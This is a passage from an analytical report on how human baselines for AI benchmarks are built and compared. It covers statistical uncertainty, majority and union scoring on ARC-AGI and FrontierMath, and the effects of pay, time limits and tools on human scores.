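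The GRE has finer score steps, but its scores are also capped. GPT-4 scored 165 out of 170 on the verbal section without image input and 169 with it, and Greenblatt warns that being this close to the maximum may make its gap to GPT-3.5 look too small. Leaving out images can also make the gap look too small. With image input, GPT-4 reached the 80th percentile on GRE Quantitative, which would have made the gap 1.5 SDs instead of 1.0.

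#### People who choose to sit an exam

LSAT candidates want to go to law school, and most SAT candidates are teenagers who want to go to college, so one standard deviation (SD) among them isn't the same as one SD among all adults or among practising lawyers. Greenblatt acknowledges applying SDs from broad exams like the SAT to people within a single profession, but he doesn't think this changes the result much compared with his other sources of error.

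On the bar exam, the effect is moderate. The SD for those who passed is about 25 points under Martínez's assumptions, compared with 35 for all first-time candidates. The 85-point improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is therefore 3.4 SDs among those who passed and 2.4 among all first-time candidates. It looks over 40% larger in the first group because that group excludes weaker candidates. It would presumably look smaller among all adults, whose knowledge of law varies far more.

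In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tried to correct for self-selection without testing more people. They gave language models a test question, the share of some group that got it right and a description of that group, and asked them to estimate the share of a larger population that would get it right. To check the method, they first had the models use the results of a subgroup, such as the younger participants, to predict the results of everyone who took the test.

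This adjustment worked well on ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests. The estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for assuming that the subgroup was typical. It worked badly on TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren, where the average error was 12 to 16 points. The models' estimates there correlated with the true results at only 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup scores, so the adjustment apparently made things worse.

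Romero and colleagues then used the method to estimate how the whole world population would score. Nobody can check those estimates, and they found that errors grow with cultural distance. At the rate Denain found on GPQA Diamond, an error of 12 points would correspond to about one order of magnitude, so the correction could add as much uncertainty as it removes.

#### Bell curve or rank order

Converting percentiles to standard deviations also assumes a particular shape for the top of the distribution, where there are few people to check it against. Greenblatt offers an alternative based on rank, in which each tenfold increase in effective compute improves a model's rank within a profession by a factor of 20. For example, a model as good as the 1,000th-best software engineer would become as good as the 50th-best. He applies this only to about the top quarter of people.

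The table compares the two rules for a profession of two million people, using his figure of 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude for the bell curve.

| Distance | OOMs at 1.2 SDs per OOM | OOMs at a 20-fold gain in rank per OOM |
|---|---|---|
| 75th to 95th percentile | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 95th to 99.9th percentile | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 99.9th percentile to the best person | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The choice between SDs and the rank rule hardly matters for an expert line at the 95th percentile, but it matters a lot if the line represents the best person in the field, since the last stretch takes an OOM more under the rank rule. Greenblatt prefers SDs overall, but he expects the rank rule to be more accurate near the top of the human range, because AI has historically taken longer to get through it than SDs would predict. He thinks the rank rule predicts progress that is too slow above the best human.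 For example, today's best Go programs would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

### Percentiles among specialists

A percentile is easier to interpret if everyone in the comparison group is a specialist. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in virology laboratories, and its website gives AI models a percentile among expert virologists. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, higher than 94% of the experts, while the older GPT-4 Turbo scored 16.8% and was at the 43rd percentile.

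These percentiles measure the range from ordinary to best practitioner, which exam percentiles can't do because most candidates haven't started practising. That range is wide on this test. The average expert scored 17 points higher than the novices in the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, and o3, which placed near the top of the profession, scored 22 points higher than the average expert. Some of that spread is luck, but the differences among virologists seem at least comparable to the difference between a virologist and an outsider.

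The test also allows a rough check on Greenblatt's rate. o1 was at the 89th percentile of virologists and o3 at the 94th, a gain of only a third of an SD, compared with about one SD in mathematics and programming contests. At that rate, going from the median virologist to the 95th percentile would take about five OOMs instead of 1.6. A smaller gain in virology is plausible, because the extra compute went largely into practising mathematics and programming. But percentiles on this test don't rise evenly with scores. o3 scored eight points more than o1, while a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored less than two points below o1. Yet Sonnet was 14 percentiles below o1, which is a bigger difference in SDs than the one between o1 and o3.

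Most reports that use the test give only the experts' average. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, compares its model with a human score of 21.1% on the text-only questions, which are 107 of the 279 in the version it describes. A developer whose model gets 30% on those questions knows that it beats the average expert, but can't tell whether it beats 60% or 90% of the experts without their individual scores.

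## How many people and questions, and how their answers are combined

Researchers rarely publish the individual scores behind a human baseline, but *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) does. Its figures show how few answers a widely used baseline can depend on. MATH has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 5,000 of them reserved for testing. The researchers gave 20 randomly chosen test problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator.

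| Student | Correct out of 20 | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't like mathematics | 8 | 40% | 22 to 61% |
| Ambivalent about mathematics | 13 | 65% | 43 to 82% |
| Likes mathematics | 14 | 70% | 48 to 85% |
| Likes mathematics | 15 | 75% | 53 to 89% |
| Attended the US national olympiad several times | 18 | 90% | 70 to 97% |
| Won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 18 | 90% | 70 to 97% |

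The two scores people usually quote, 40% and 90%, each come from one person. If the low score had come from the student who is ambivalent about mathematics rather than the one who dislikes it, the gap would have been 25 points instead of 50.

The last column shows which accuracies on the whole test set are compatible with each result. It uses the Wilson method, whose formula *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark, gives for its own error bars:

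[p + z²/2n ± z√((p(1 − p) + z²/4n) / n)] / (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The more familiar method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which would put the medallist between 77% and 103%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against this method for small tests, partly because it gives a perfect score an interval of zero width. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found in simulations with 15 questions that a standard t interval contained the true accuracy 72% of the time, compared with 96% for a Wilson interval.

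The 50-point gap between the two quoted students is also very uncertain. If we treat their results as independent, the gap could be anywhere from about 21 to 70 points, before any conversion into compute. The uncertainty is probably a little smaller than that, because both students worked on the same problems.

Some of the spread in the six students' scores is due to luck. If all six had a true accuracy of 72%, their actual average, we would still expect the best to score about 84% on 20 problems and the worst about 59%. The observed spread is twice as wide, so the students clearly differed in ability, but comparing only the highest and lowest scorers tends to exaggerate that difference.

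When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab uses these scores for Level 5, the hardest level, it relies on even fewer answers. If MATH's five levels were equally common, only about four of the 20 problems would have been at Level 5. The medallist missed two problems, both through small arithmetic errors. The published scores don't show whether those two were at Level 5, so he could have got anywhere from half to all of the four right.

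### More questions can't replace more people

A Wilson interval accounts only for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. We could use it to estimate how the student who dislikes mathematics might do on the other 4,980 problems, but not how another student who dislikes mathematics would do.

Ellis (2023), in *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms*, cites a formula that separates the two sources of error. If n people all answer the same m questions, then

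variance of the average score = V(people)/n + V(questions)/m + V(rest)/(n × m)

V(people) is how much people's true accuracy varies, and V(questions) is how much the questions vary in difficulty. V(rest) covers everything else, such as a good student missing an easy problem. Adding questions shrinks the last two terms but doesn't change the first.

For right-or-wrong answers with an average of 72%, the three variances add up to about 0.20. A value of 0.03 for people fits the spread of the six MATH scores. The table splits the remainder into 0.05 for questions and 0.12 for the rest, which is a guess without the individual answers.

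| People | Questions each | Answers collected | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | ±38 points |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | ±35 points |
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | ±34 points |
| 6 | 20 | 120 | ±18 points |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | ±13 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | ±9 points |

One student who worked through the entire test set would estimate the group's average only slightly better than one who did 20 problems. Six students doing 20 problems each would give an estimate nearly twice as accurate as that of the student who did the whole set, with a fortieth of the work. Twenty people who each answered one different question would give a margin of error of about 20 points, half that of one person answering all 20.

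The number of people needed depends on how alike they are. The six students ranged from someone who dislikes mathematics to one of the best contestants in the world, so one student's score is a poor guide to the others'. Gold medallists presumably differ much less. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, the error in a baseline from one medallist on 20 problems would come mainly from using so few problems, and a longer test would be worthwhile.

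The same limit appears when an AI model grades other models' answers, with the judge in place of the human participant. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that on AlpacaEval 2, which is graded this way, one judge needed 153 questions to be as reliable as two judges with 30. On MT-Bench, which is also graded this way, no number of questions would raise a single judge's reliability above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

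Even in a large sample, dropouts can make the average score uncertain. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested crowdworkers on ARC, a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the participant works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. On the 400 evaluation puzzles, 946 people, about ten per puzzle, averaged 64.2%. But a quarter of them quit before finishing their five puzzles. The average is 55.9% if every missing answer is counted as wrong and 68.9% if every one is counted as right. LeGris and colleagues point out that both assumptions are extreme, but the 13-point gap is far larger than the sampling error of such a large study.

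Most baselines also test people on fewer questions than they test models on. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks on which models appeared to beat people. On its BoolQ task, the human score of 89% came from 100 questions, about 3% of the test set. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for that score is 81% to 94%. The five leading models scored between 90.5% and 92.4%, which is above the human score but within the interval. If people and models had answered the same 100 questions, an unusually easy or hard selection would at least have affected both.

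### Average, majority, best person and union

Once several people have answered the same questions, researchers can turn their answers into a single score in at least four ways. In this made-up case, three people answer five yes/no questions:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | 60% |
| Ben | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 40% |
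| Chloe | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | 40% |

Their average score is 47%. A majority vote gets the first two questions right, so it scores 40%. Ana has the best individual score, 60%. The union score, the share of questions that at least one person got right, is 80%. A paper could report any of these four scores as "human performance".

#### Majority votes

CommonsenseQA 2.0 (CSQA2) consists of 14,343 yes/no questions, such as whether a playing card can cut soft cheese. In *CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022), people answered questions they had not seen before. Individuals averaged 90.3%, and the majority vote was right on 94.1% of questions. The abstract gives only the majority-vote figure as human performance.

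Voting removed about 40% of the errors, less than it would have if the voters had made mistakes independently. In that case, the majority of three people with 90.3% accuracy would be right 97.4% of the time. The voters probably tended to get the same questions wrong. The answer key also came largely from other people's votes, processed by a statistical model, so a vote has some advantage over a well-informed person whose answer is unusual.

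A majority vote improves accuracy only on questions that most people tend to get right. Suppose misleading questions leave each novice with a 40% chance of answering correctly, while each expert has an 80% chance. Taking the majority answer of three people lowers the novices' accuracy to about 35% and raises the experts' to about 90%. This widens the gap from 40 points to about 54 without changing anyone's answers.

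Declerck and colleagues found that SuperGLUE's overall human score combines majority votes of five people on most of the tasks with a plain average on Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Word in Context is one of the few tasks on which people still outscored the models, 80% to about 77%, and a majority vote might have increased their lead.

#### The best person

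The best individual's score, which TasteVal uses as its expert line, tends to rise with the number of participants because a larger group is more likely to include someone outstanding or lucky.

In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, describes changing its human baseline to reduce the effect of luck. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, and players are scored on how few actions they need compared with the baseline. The baseline was originally the second-best player on each level. In at least one level, however, players had to make an early choice blindly that could put the lowest action count out of reach, so a lucky player set a standard that skill alone couldn't match. ARC Prize therefore moved the baseline to the median player. Together with a higher cap on the score per level, this raised scores by only half a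 point, but a score of 100% now means playing as efficiently as a typical person who solves the level, rather than as one of the best.

#### The union

Union scores rise quickly with the size of the group. If each person has a probability p of solving a problem, at least one of n people solves it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A group of ten people who each solve 20% of the problems reaches 89% together, and a group of ten who each solve 60% reaches nearly 100%. Combining their answers shrinks the gap from 40 points to 11. At Denain's rate of 12 points per OOM, the width would fall from more than three OOMs to less than one.

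LeGris and colleagues report both the average and the union, for one, two and three attempts per puzzle:

| Attempts allowed | Average person | Solved by at least one person |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| Two | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Three | 64.2% | 98.8% |

No one in the study could have scored 98.8%, because each person saw only five of the 400 puzzles. One in six people solved none of the puzzles they tried.

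### The 100% panel on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. When ARC Prize (2025) launched it, the results table had two human entries: 60% for the average participant and 100% for a "human panel". A task counted as solved by the panel if at least two people had solved it within two attempts.

The 100% follows from how the benchmark's makers chose the tasks. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 people on a larger pool of tasks and kept a task only if at least two of them had solved it, or at least one part of it, within two attempts. The panel's rule was therefore almost certain to give 100% on the remaining tasks. This is useful evidence that people can solve the tasks, but no person or team achieved that score.

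Several averages for the same study are in circulation:

| Score | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 75% | Attempts on the final tasks, averaged task by task |
| 66% | Attempted test grids, pooled after selection |
| 62% | All attempts in the study, including those on discarded tasks |
| 60% | The average in ARC Prize's results table |
| 53% or lower | An outside estimate for the tasks on which ARC Prize ranks models |

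The outside estimate comes from *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. According to a chart in Chollet and colleagues' paper, nine or ten people tried each of the 120 tasks in the set used for ranking models, and on average about 4.8 of them solved it. The essay suggests that easier training tasks raised the 75%. It also reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 85%, which is above every average in the table and below the panel's score.

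According to the essay, the panel's rule can also let hard tasks through by chance. A task that only one person in nine can solve should arguably not count as easy for humans, but if nine people try it, there is a 26% chance that two or more succeed and the task passes the selection. Over 300 candidate tasks failed the selection, which suggests that the pool contained many difficult ones.

Even the comparison with the older benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, mixes results from two and three attempts. ARC Prize's table gives an average human score of 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, with a note that all scores allow two attempts, but LeGris and colleagues found that average after three. After two, it was 60.2%, practically the same as the 60% on ARC-AGI-2. It is also unclear where the panel's 98% on ARC-AGI-1 comes from. It could be the 97.8% of tasks that at least one of LeGris and colleagues' participants solved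 within two attempts, or it could be a single person's score, since *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) mentions two early testers who scored 97% and 98% and together solved every task.

ARC Prize also describes the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, as "100% solvable by humans" because at least two people beat each game. On the 25 public games, participants succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42%).

### The FrontierMath competition

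In 2025, Epoch AI held a competition at MIT to find out how well people do on its FrontierMath benchmark, which then had about 300 unpublished mathematics problems. The problems range from advanced undergraduate level to ones that Fields Medal winners find hard. The roughly 40 participants were exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts, many with a doctorate or working towards one. They worked in eight teams of four or five, and each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI.

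Seven of the problems were general ones that a strong undergraduate could attempt. The other 16 were research-level problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, chosen to suit the experts who had signed up. Epoch AI removed an eighth general problem because its author was a participant.

Each team solved three to six of the 23 problems (13% to 26%), with an average of 19%. The union score, which counts a problem as solved if at least one team solved it, is eight of 23 (35%). OpenAI's o4-mini, at medium reasoning, solved five problems (22%), all of which at least one team had also solved. Its score is above the team average and below the union score, but neither comparison is statistically secure because, with only 23 problems, the Wilson interval for the model's score runs from 10% to 42%. Epoch AI regards the model and the average team as roughly level.

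#### What a union of eight teams measures

Counting a problem as solved if any of eight teams solved it is like giving a model eight attempts at each problem and counting the best one, which AI researchers call pass@8. The model actually had only one attempt at each problem (pass@1).

Extra attempts help models too. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a test on 48 even harder problems, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs and eight across both, which raised its score from 13% to 17%. Burnham (2025), in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, pooled all of Epoch AI's runs and called the result "pass@the-kitchen-sink". By that count, models had solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once by October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

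Eight of the 23 problems (35%) were solved by at least one of the eight teams, and the other 15 by none. If all problems had been equally hard and each team had independently had a 19% chance of solving each one, at least one team would have solved 81% of them. The actual share was lower because the teams mostly solved the same problems. They gave about 35 correct answers in total, so each of the eight solved problems was solved by more than four teams on average.

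The team average of 19%, by contrast, is probably too low for what a well-staffed team could do in the same time. Epoch AI had wanted every team to include an expert in each of the four advanced fields, but none of the eight did, and in most teams about half the members were undergraduates. Suppose a team solves 30% of the problems in fields where it has an expert and 5% in the others. With experts in two of the four fields, it averages 17.5%, and with experts in all four it would reach 30%. A university department or company assembling a team for such problems would first recruit experts in the missing fields.

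Counting a problem as solved if any team solved it partly corrects for gaps in a team's expertise, since a team with a topologist can solve a topology problem that the others couldn't. But it also counts lucky successes on problems where every team had the right expert. Epoch AI therefore estimates human performance on the 23 problems at around 20 to 30%, between the two figures.

#### Reweighting by difficulty

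The competition had a larger share of very hard problems than FrontierMath as a whole. Epoch AI sorts the problems into three tiers and recalculated the scores as if the competition had the same mix of tiers as the full benchmark.

| Tier | Competition | Full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (about undergraduate level) | 17% | 20% |
| 2 (about graduate level) | 13% | 40% |
| 3 (about research level) | 70% | 40% |

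The adjustment raised the team average from 19% to about 30%, and the share of questions solved by at least one team from 35% to 52%. Epoch AI concluded that the most informative baseline for the whole benchmark is somewhere between 30% and 50%, but doubted that the adjustment was any good.

The percentages allow a reconstruction of the union. Tier 1 had four problems in the competition, Tier 2 had three and Tier 3 had 16. The reported scores fit if the teams between them solved all four from Tier 1, two from Tier 2 and two from Tier 3:

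20% × 4/4 + 40% × 2/3 + 40% × 2/16 = 52%

Three problems carry 40% of the weight. If a team had solved the remaining Tier 2 problem, the union would have risen by 13 points, to 65%, whereas solving one more Tier 3 problem would have added 2.5 points.

Epoch AI checked the reweighting on o4-mini, which scored 22% in the competition. Reweighting raises that to about 37%, but the model's measured score on the full benchmark was 19%. This may be because the competition's easier problems were easier than others in the same tiers. If reweighting inflated the human scores by the same factor, the team average on the full benchmark would be about 15% and the union about 27%, about half the published figures.

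Some of the problems may also be faulty. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. A month later, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a new version corrected 123 problems in the first three tiers and removed five. If the competition had the same share of faulty problems, about eight of its 23 were affected, and a team that solved one of them correctly may have got no credit. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used the 35% union as the score of a committee of experts, so an error in that figure would also move a tier on its scale.

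### Matching human and model scoring

For most human scores, there is a way of scoring a model that follows the same rule:

| Human score | Matching model score |
|---|---|
| Average person, one attempt | Average of several runs, one attempt each |
| Average person, two attempts per question | Average of several runs, two attempts per question |
| Majority vote of five people | Majority vote of five runs |
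| Best of three people on the whole test | Best of three complete runs |
| Solved by at least one of eight teams | Solved in at least one of eight runs |

Human and model scores are most comparable when both are averages. Eight runs of one model share the same training, whereas eight teams have different specialists, so runs of several different models would be a fairer counterpart to a union of teams. A model that needs someone to pick the right answer out of eight is also less useful than one that gets it right the first time, and a team is likewise less useful if nobody knows which member to believe.

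Using the same rule for combining answers in the novice and expert lines matters even more when measuring the width of the human range. An analyst who took ARC-AGI-2's 60% as the novice line and its 100% as the expert line would find a 40-point range, even though both scores come from the same group of people. The individual average is the safest choice for both lines because it doesn't rise or fall systematically with the number of participants.

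If only a union will do, both groups should be the same size. When ten novices and five experts have answered each question, the ten can be reduced to five on paper. For a question that c of n people solved, the chance that a random group of k includes at least one of them is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. If three of ten novices solved a question, a group of five would include a solver 92% of the time, so the question adds 0.92 to the novices' total instead of 1.

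People and models should also answer the same questions. If people can get through only part of a long test, researchers can rescore the models' existing answers on that part, as Epoch AI did with o4-mini on the 23 problems. A random part with the same mix of difficulty as the whole test is best, because reweighting afterwards can leave 40% of a score depending on three problems. The margin of error should cover the choice of both people and questions. One way to do this is to recalculate the score many times, each time drawing participants and questions at random from those in the study, with repeats allowed. With a single participant, this method can't measure how much people differ, so researchers should label the score "one person".

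## Pay, time limits and tools

The same people can get very different scores on the same questions, depending on how researchers pay them, how long they have and what they may consult. The gap between novices and experts looks wider if these conditions lower only the novices' scores, and narrower if they lower only the experts'. The usual margin of error accounts for the choice of people and questions but not for these conditions.

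Carelessness is the simplest case. If people answer a share c of the questions without trying, their score falls by

c × (s − g)

where s is the score they would get if they tried throughout and g is the chance level. Suppose people click at random on a fifth of the questions in a four-option test. Someone who would otherwise score 90% loses 13 points, while someone who would otherwise score 30% loses one. Low pay is therefore unlikely to matter much for novices on a test like GPQA, where they are close to chance anyway. It can matter a lot for crowdworkers on a reading test that most adults can do.

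Carelessness can lower experts' scores more than novices', although experts are probably careless less often. If both groups were equally careless, a 60-point gap between them would shrink to 48 points. Denain found 12 points per order of magnitude on GPQA Diamond, so this 12-point reduction is equivalent to a whole order of magnitude.

### What people earned on SuperGLUE and SQuAD

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi and colleagues compiled the conditions behind the human scores on SuperGLUE's language tasks. The table shows five of the ten tasks.

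| Task | Pay per hour | Who qualified | Human score | Best of five leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD | $3.60 | Crowdworkers with a 95% acceptance rate on earlier tasks | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| RTE | $17 ($7.60 in training) | People with at least 65% on 20 practice examples | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| BoolQ | $23.75 | Crowdworkers at or above the median in training | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| COPA | $23.75 | Crowdworkers at or above the median in training | 100 | 99.4 |
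| MultiRC | Undeclared | Four native speakers | 81.8 | 89.6 |

Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that the $3.60 rate could be one reason models beat people on ReCoRD, and that the unknown rate might explain the low human score on MultiRC. This is conjecture, and there is little support for it in the table. The ReCoRD workers scored higher than the BoolQ workers, who earned more than six times as much. The tasks also differ in difficulty, and the best-paid workers had passed the strictest entrance test, so even if scores rose with pay, we couldn't tell whether pay was the cause.

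The same problem affects SQuAD, on which people answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Workers on the first version earned $9 an hour and were supposed to answer five questions in two minutes (24 seconds each). Workers on the second earned $10.50 an hour and had a minute per question. The best models beat people by 8.3 points on the first version and 4.1 on the second. More time may have helped people on the second version, but that version also used the workers' majority vote as the human answer, whereas the first compared one worker's answer with the others'.

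### Experiments that varied pay

Isolating the effect of pay requires an experiment. In *Raising the Stakes for Online Learning*, Schwab and Somerville (2022) showed 106 young adults four short educational videos and asked them 32 multiple-choice questions on the content. One group earned a bonus of 50 cents per correct answer in addition to the standard compensation, and the other got no bonus. The groups averaged 23.70 and 23.66 correct answers, so the bonus made practically no difference.

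In a second experiment, everyone could earn the bonus on two of the videos but not on the other two. This time people did significantly better on the paid questions, both immediately and in a surprise quiz about a week later. Schwab and Somerville think people respond to a bonus when they can compare it with no bonus. People may also have saved their effort for the paid questions, which could explain some of the difference but wouldn't raise their score on a test where every question pays the same.

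A smaller study, *Priming Intelligent Behavior*, did find a difference between groups. About 40 people took a general-knowledge test for a flat 50 pence, and half earned another 20 pence per correct answer. The group offered the bonus scored 0.63 standard deviations higher and typically spent 10.7 seconds per question, compared with 9.0 for the other group. The evidence is weak, because the reported p-value of 0.026 comes from a one-sided test and a two-sided test would give about 0.05. On a benchmark where scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of this size would move the average by about nine points, or roughly three quarters of an order of magnitude at Denain's rate.

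The largest effects come from IQ tests. *Response to Difficulty Drives Variation in IQ Test Performance* replots a meta-analysis by Duckworth and colleagues in which pay raised scores by up to about 15 IQ points, or one standard deviation. The average gain was smaller, and the effect depended on the size of the reward.

Results from schools, which Schwab and Somerville review, are mixed:

- A dollar per correct answer improved the mathematics scores of American 8th graders but not those of 12th graders, and even ten dollars per answer didn't help 12th graders.
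- In another study, 12th graders did better on a reading test when they could earn $15 for each of two randomly chosen questions, paid right after the exam.
- In a series of experiments near Chicago, rewards improved test scores when students got the money immediately, but the effect was no longer significant when they had to wait a month.
- Rewards for passing first-year exams at a university in Amsterdam helped high-ability students and harmed low-ability ones.

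The Amsterdam result concerns a year of studying, which is very different from an hour of questions, so it may not apply to benchmarks. If it did, bonuses would widen the gap between the novice and expert baselines.

None of these experiments used an AI benchmark. Most plausibly, pay matters when people would otherwise not try. Schwab and Somerville's participants sat in a quiet laboratory, knew they would see their score and got about 74% right in both groups, so they probably could not have tried much harder. An anonymous crowdworker earning $3.60 an hour may be able to try a lot harder.

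### Flat fees, bonuses and prizes

A flat fee per task rewards speed. A worker who gets $1.25 for a five-minute task earns $15 an hour, but finishing in half the time doubles the rate to $30. Hourly pay removes that reason to hurry. A bonus per correct answer gives people a reason to be careful, but it also gives those who work unsupervised at home a reason to look up the answers.

Prizes motivate mainly those who think they can win. In the FrontierMath competition, Epoch AI offered $1,000, $800 and $400 to the top three teams, and $150 (about $33 an hour) to each of the other participants. Split among five people, the first prize is $200 each and the third is $80, so unless the winners also received the $150, members of the third-place team earned less than participants whose teams placed below them.

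The scoring rules also rewarded something slightly different from the published human baseline, which is the share of problems solved. Teams earned two points for an advanced problem, one for a general problem, and an extra point for each field in which they solved at least one, because Epoch AI wanted answers from a range of fields. A team that skipped an easy general problem to work on an advanced one may have improved its chance of a prize while lowering that share.

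Soohak's participants got $340, about $76 an hour for a four-and-a-half-hour session. Son and colleagues mention no bonus for high scores. They noticed that people tended to avoid long, notation-heavy problems even when these weren't especially hard, while AI models put similar effort into short and long ones. A bonus for the long problems might have changed that, but skipping them is also sensible when time is short.

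### Time limits

A time limit lowers scores most for people who could still make progress. A chemist may need another hour to work out the product of a reaction, but someone who has never heard of the reaction gains little from the extra time. The out-of-domain PhDs on GPQA spent over half an hour per question with web access and answered only 34% correctly.

A simple model shows the effect on the gap. Suppose a person could eventually solve a share m of the problems, and the time needed follows an exponential distribution with an average of T. After t minutes per problem they have solved

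m × (1 − e^(−t/T))

In this made-up case, specialists could eventually solve 80% and novices 20%, and the solvable problems take both groups an hour on average.

| Minutes per problem | Novices | Specialists | Gap | Width at 12 points per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4% | 18% | 13 points | 1.1 OOMs |
| 60 | 13% | 51% | 38 points | 3.2 OOMs |
| 240 | 20% | 79% | 59 points | 4.9 OOMs |

The people and problems are the same in every row. If the problems took a minute on average instead of an hour, both groups would nearly reach their maximum in 15 minutes, and a longer limit would make little difference. Short limits are therefore harmless on quick factual questions but can hide most of the difference between specialists and novices on long problems.

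Time limits can be severe. *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of long web research tasks, gave people 12 minutes per task, and the five human scores it reports are 47, 40, 15, 6 and 1. It assumes that people with unlimited time would score close to 100%, because human experts wrote the reference answers. The limit probably lowers scores a lot, but nobody measured the untimed score, so the exact size of the drop is unknown. AI research agents take roughly 12 minutes too, so the limit is fair in one sense, but the resulting score mostly measures how fast people work.

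The FrontierMath teams had more time per problem. Each team of four or five people had four and a half hours for 23 problems, or 47 to 59 person-minutes per problem. Participants who answered a survey afterwards said they had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Epoch AI thinks it is very possible that people would have done substantially better with more time.

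#### Human scores at several time budgets

*PaperBench* (2025) tracked how people's scores changed over days of work. Eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning tried to replicate published machine-learning papers by writing the code from scratch. They made three attempts at each of four papers, working part-time over up to four weeks. The researchers logged the participants' hours and graded snapshots of their work. They also ran OpenAI's o1 for 36 hours, grading its work after 1, 3, 6 and 12 hours and at the end.

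The model was ahead at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour. People started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and overtook it after 24 hours. The final scores, by type of requirement, were:

| Requirement | Best human attempts, three papers | o1 after 36 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 72% | 42% |
| Running it successfully | 20% | 7% |
| Matching the paper's results | 9% | 1% |

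An expert baseline taken from the first few hours would be below o1's score, and one taken from the end would be well above it. The late human scores are somewhat inflated, because after the first week only the best of the three attempts on each paper continued.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, describes the same pattern in terms of money, with AI agents beating people at low budgets and falling behind at high ones. It calls the budget at which people overtake the agents the expenditure horizon. By October 2026, however, a large budget no longer guaranteed people a lead. On TasteVal, whose experts had up to 120 hours per task, Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts at about a thirtieth of the average cost per run. TasteVal's eight tasks differ from METR's, so both results can be right.

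Researchers can also set a target score and record how long people take to reach it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) did this for one set of tasks. For another set, RE-Bench, people had eight hours to score as high as they could. Recording the time is more informative when nearly everyone can eventually reach the target, but if many people never would, it is better to record their scores.

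### Search engines, calculators and AI assistants

Tools can raise scores at either end of the range. A search engine helps novices most when the answer is a fact they can find without knowing the field, and it helps specialists more when the hard part is knowing what to search for. The students tested on MATH had no calculators. The Olympiad medallist scored 90%, and his only two mistakes were small arithmetic errors, so he might have scored 100% with a calculator.

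Rules about tools can be hard to follow consistently. For *LongReasonArena* (2025), seven computer science students volunteered to answer 20 questions from the benchmark's easiest level. They could search for solutions and use computational tools, but were not to run code that solved the whole problem. They got 75% right in about four minutes per question. Each student had to decide which uses of tools the rule allowed, and a looser reading would presumably have raised the score.

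AI assistants raise the same issue on a larger scale. The FrontierMath and Soohak competitions banned them, and Soohak's organisers also asked participants to avoid search features that use AI. TasteVal's experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. PaperBench's participants could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. RE-Bench also allowed AI tools, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* warns that this may have raised the human scores on that benchmark.

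When experts can use AI tools, their baseline score rises as the tools improve, even if the experts stay the same. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents for businesses, had two people attempt each task with a soft limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the AI system they were compared with. The AI system did worse than the stronger person on most tasks, and no better than either person on three of them. The difference mostly shows what a person adds to Opus 4.8, which is useful for a company deciding whether to keep someone involved, but it reveals little about how good people are without AI.

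### Crowdworkers who use chatbots

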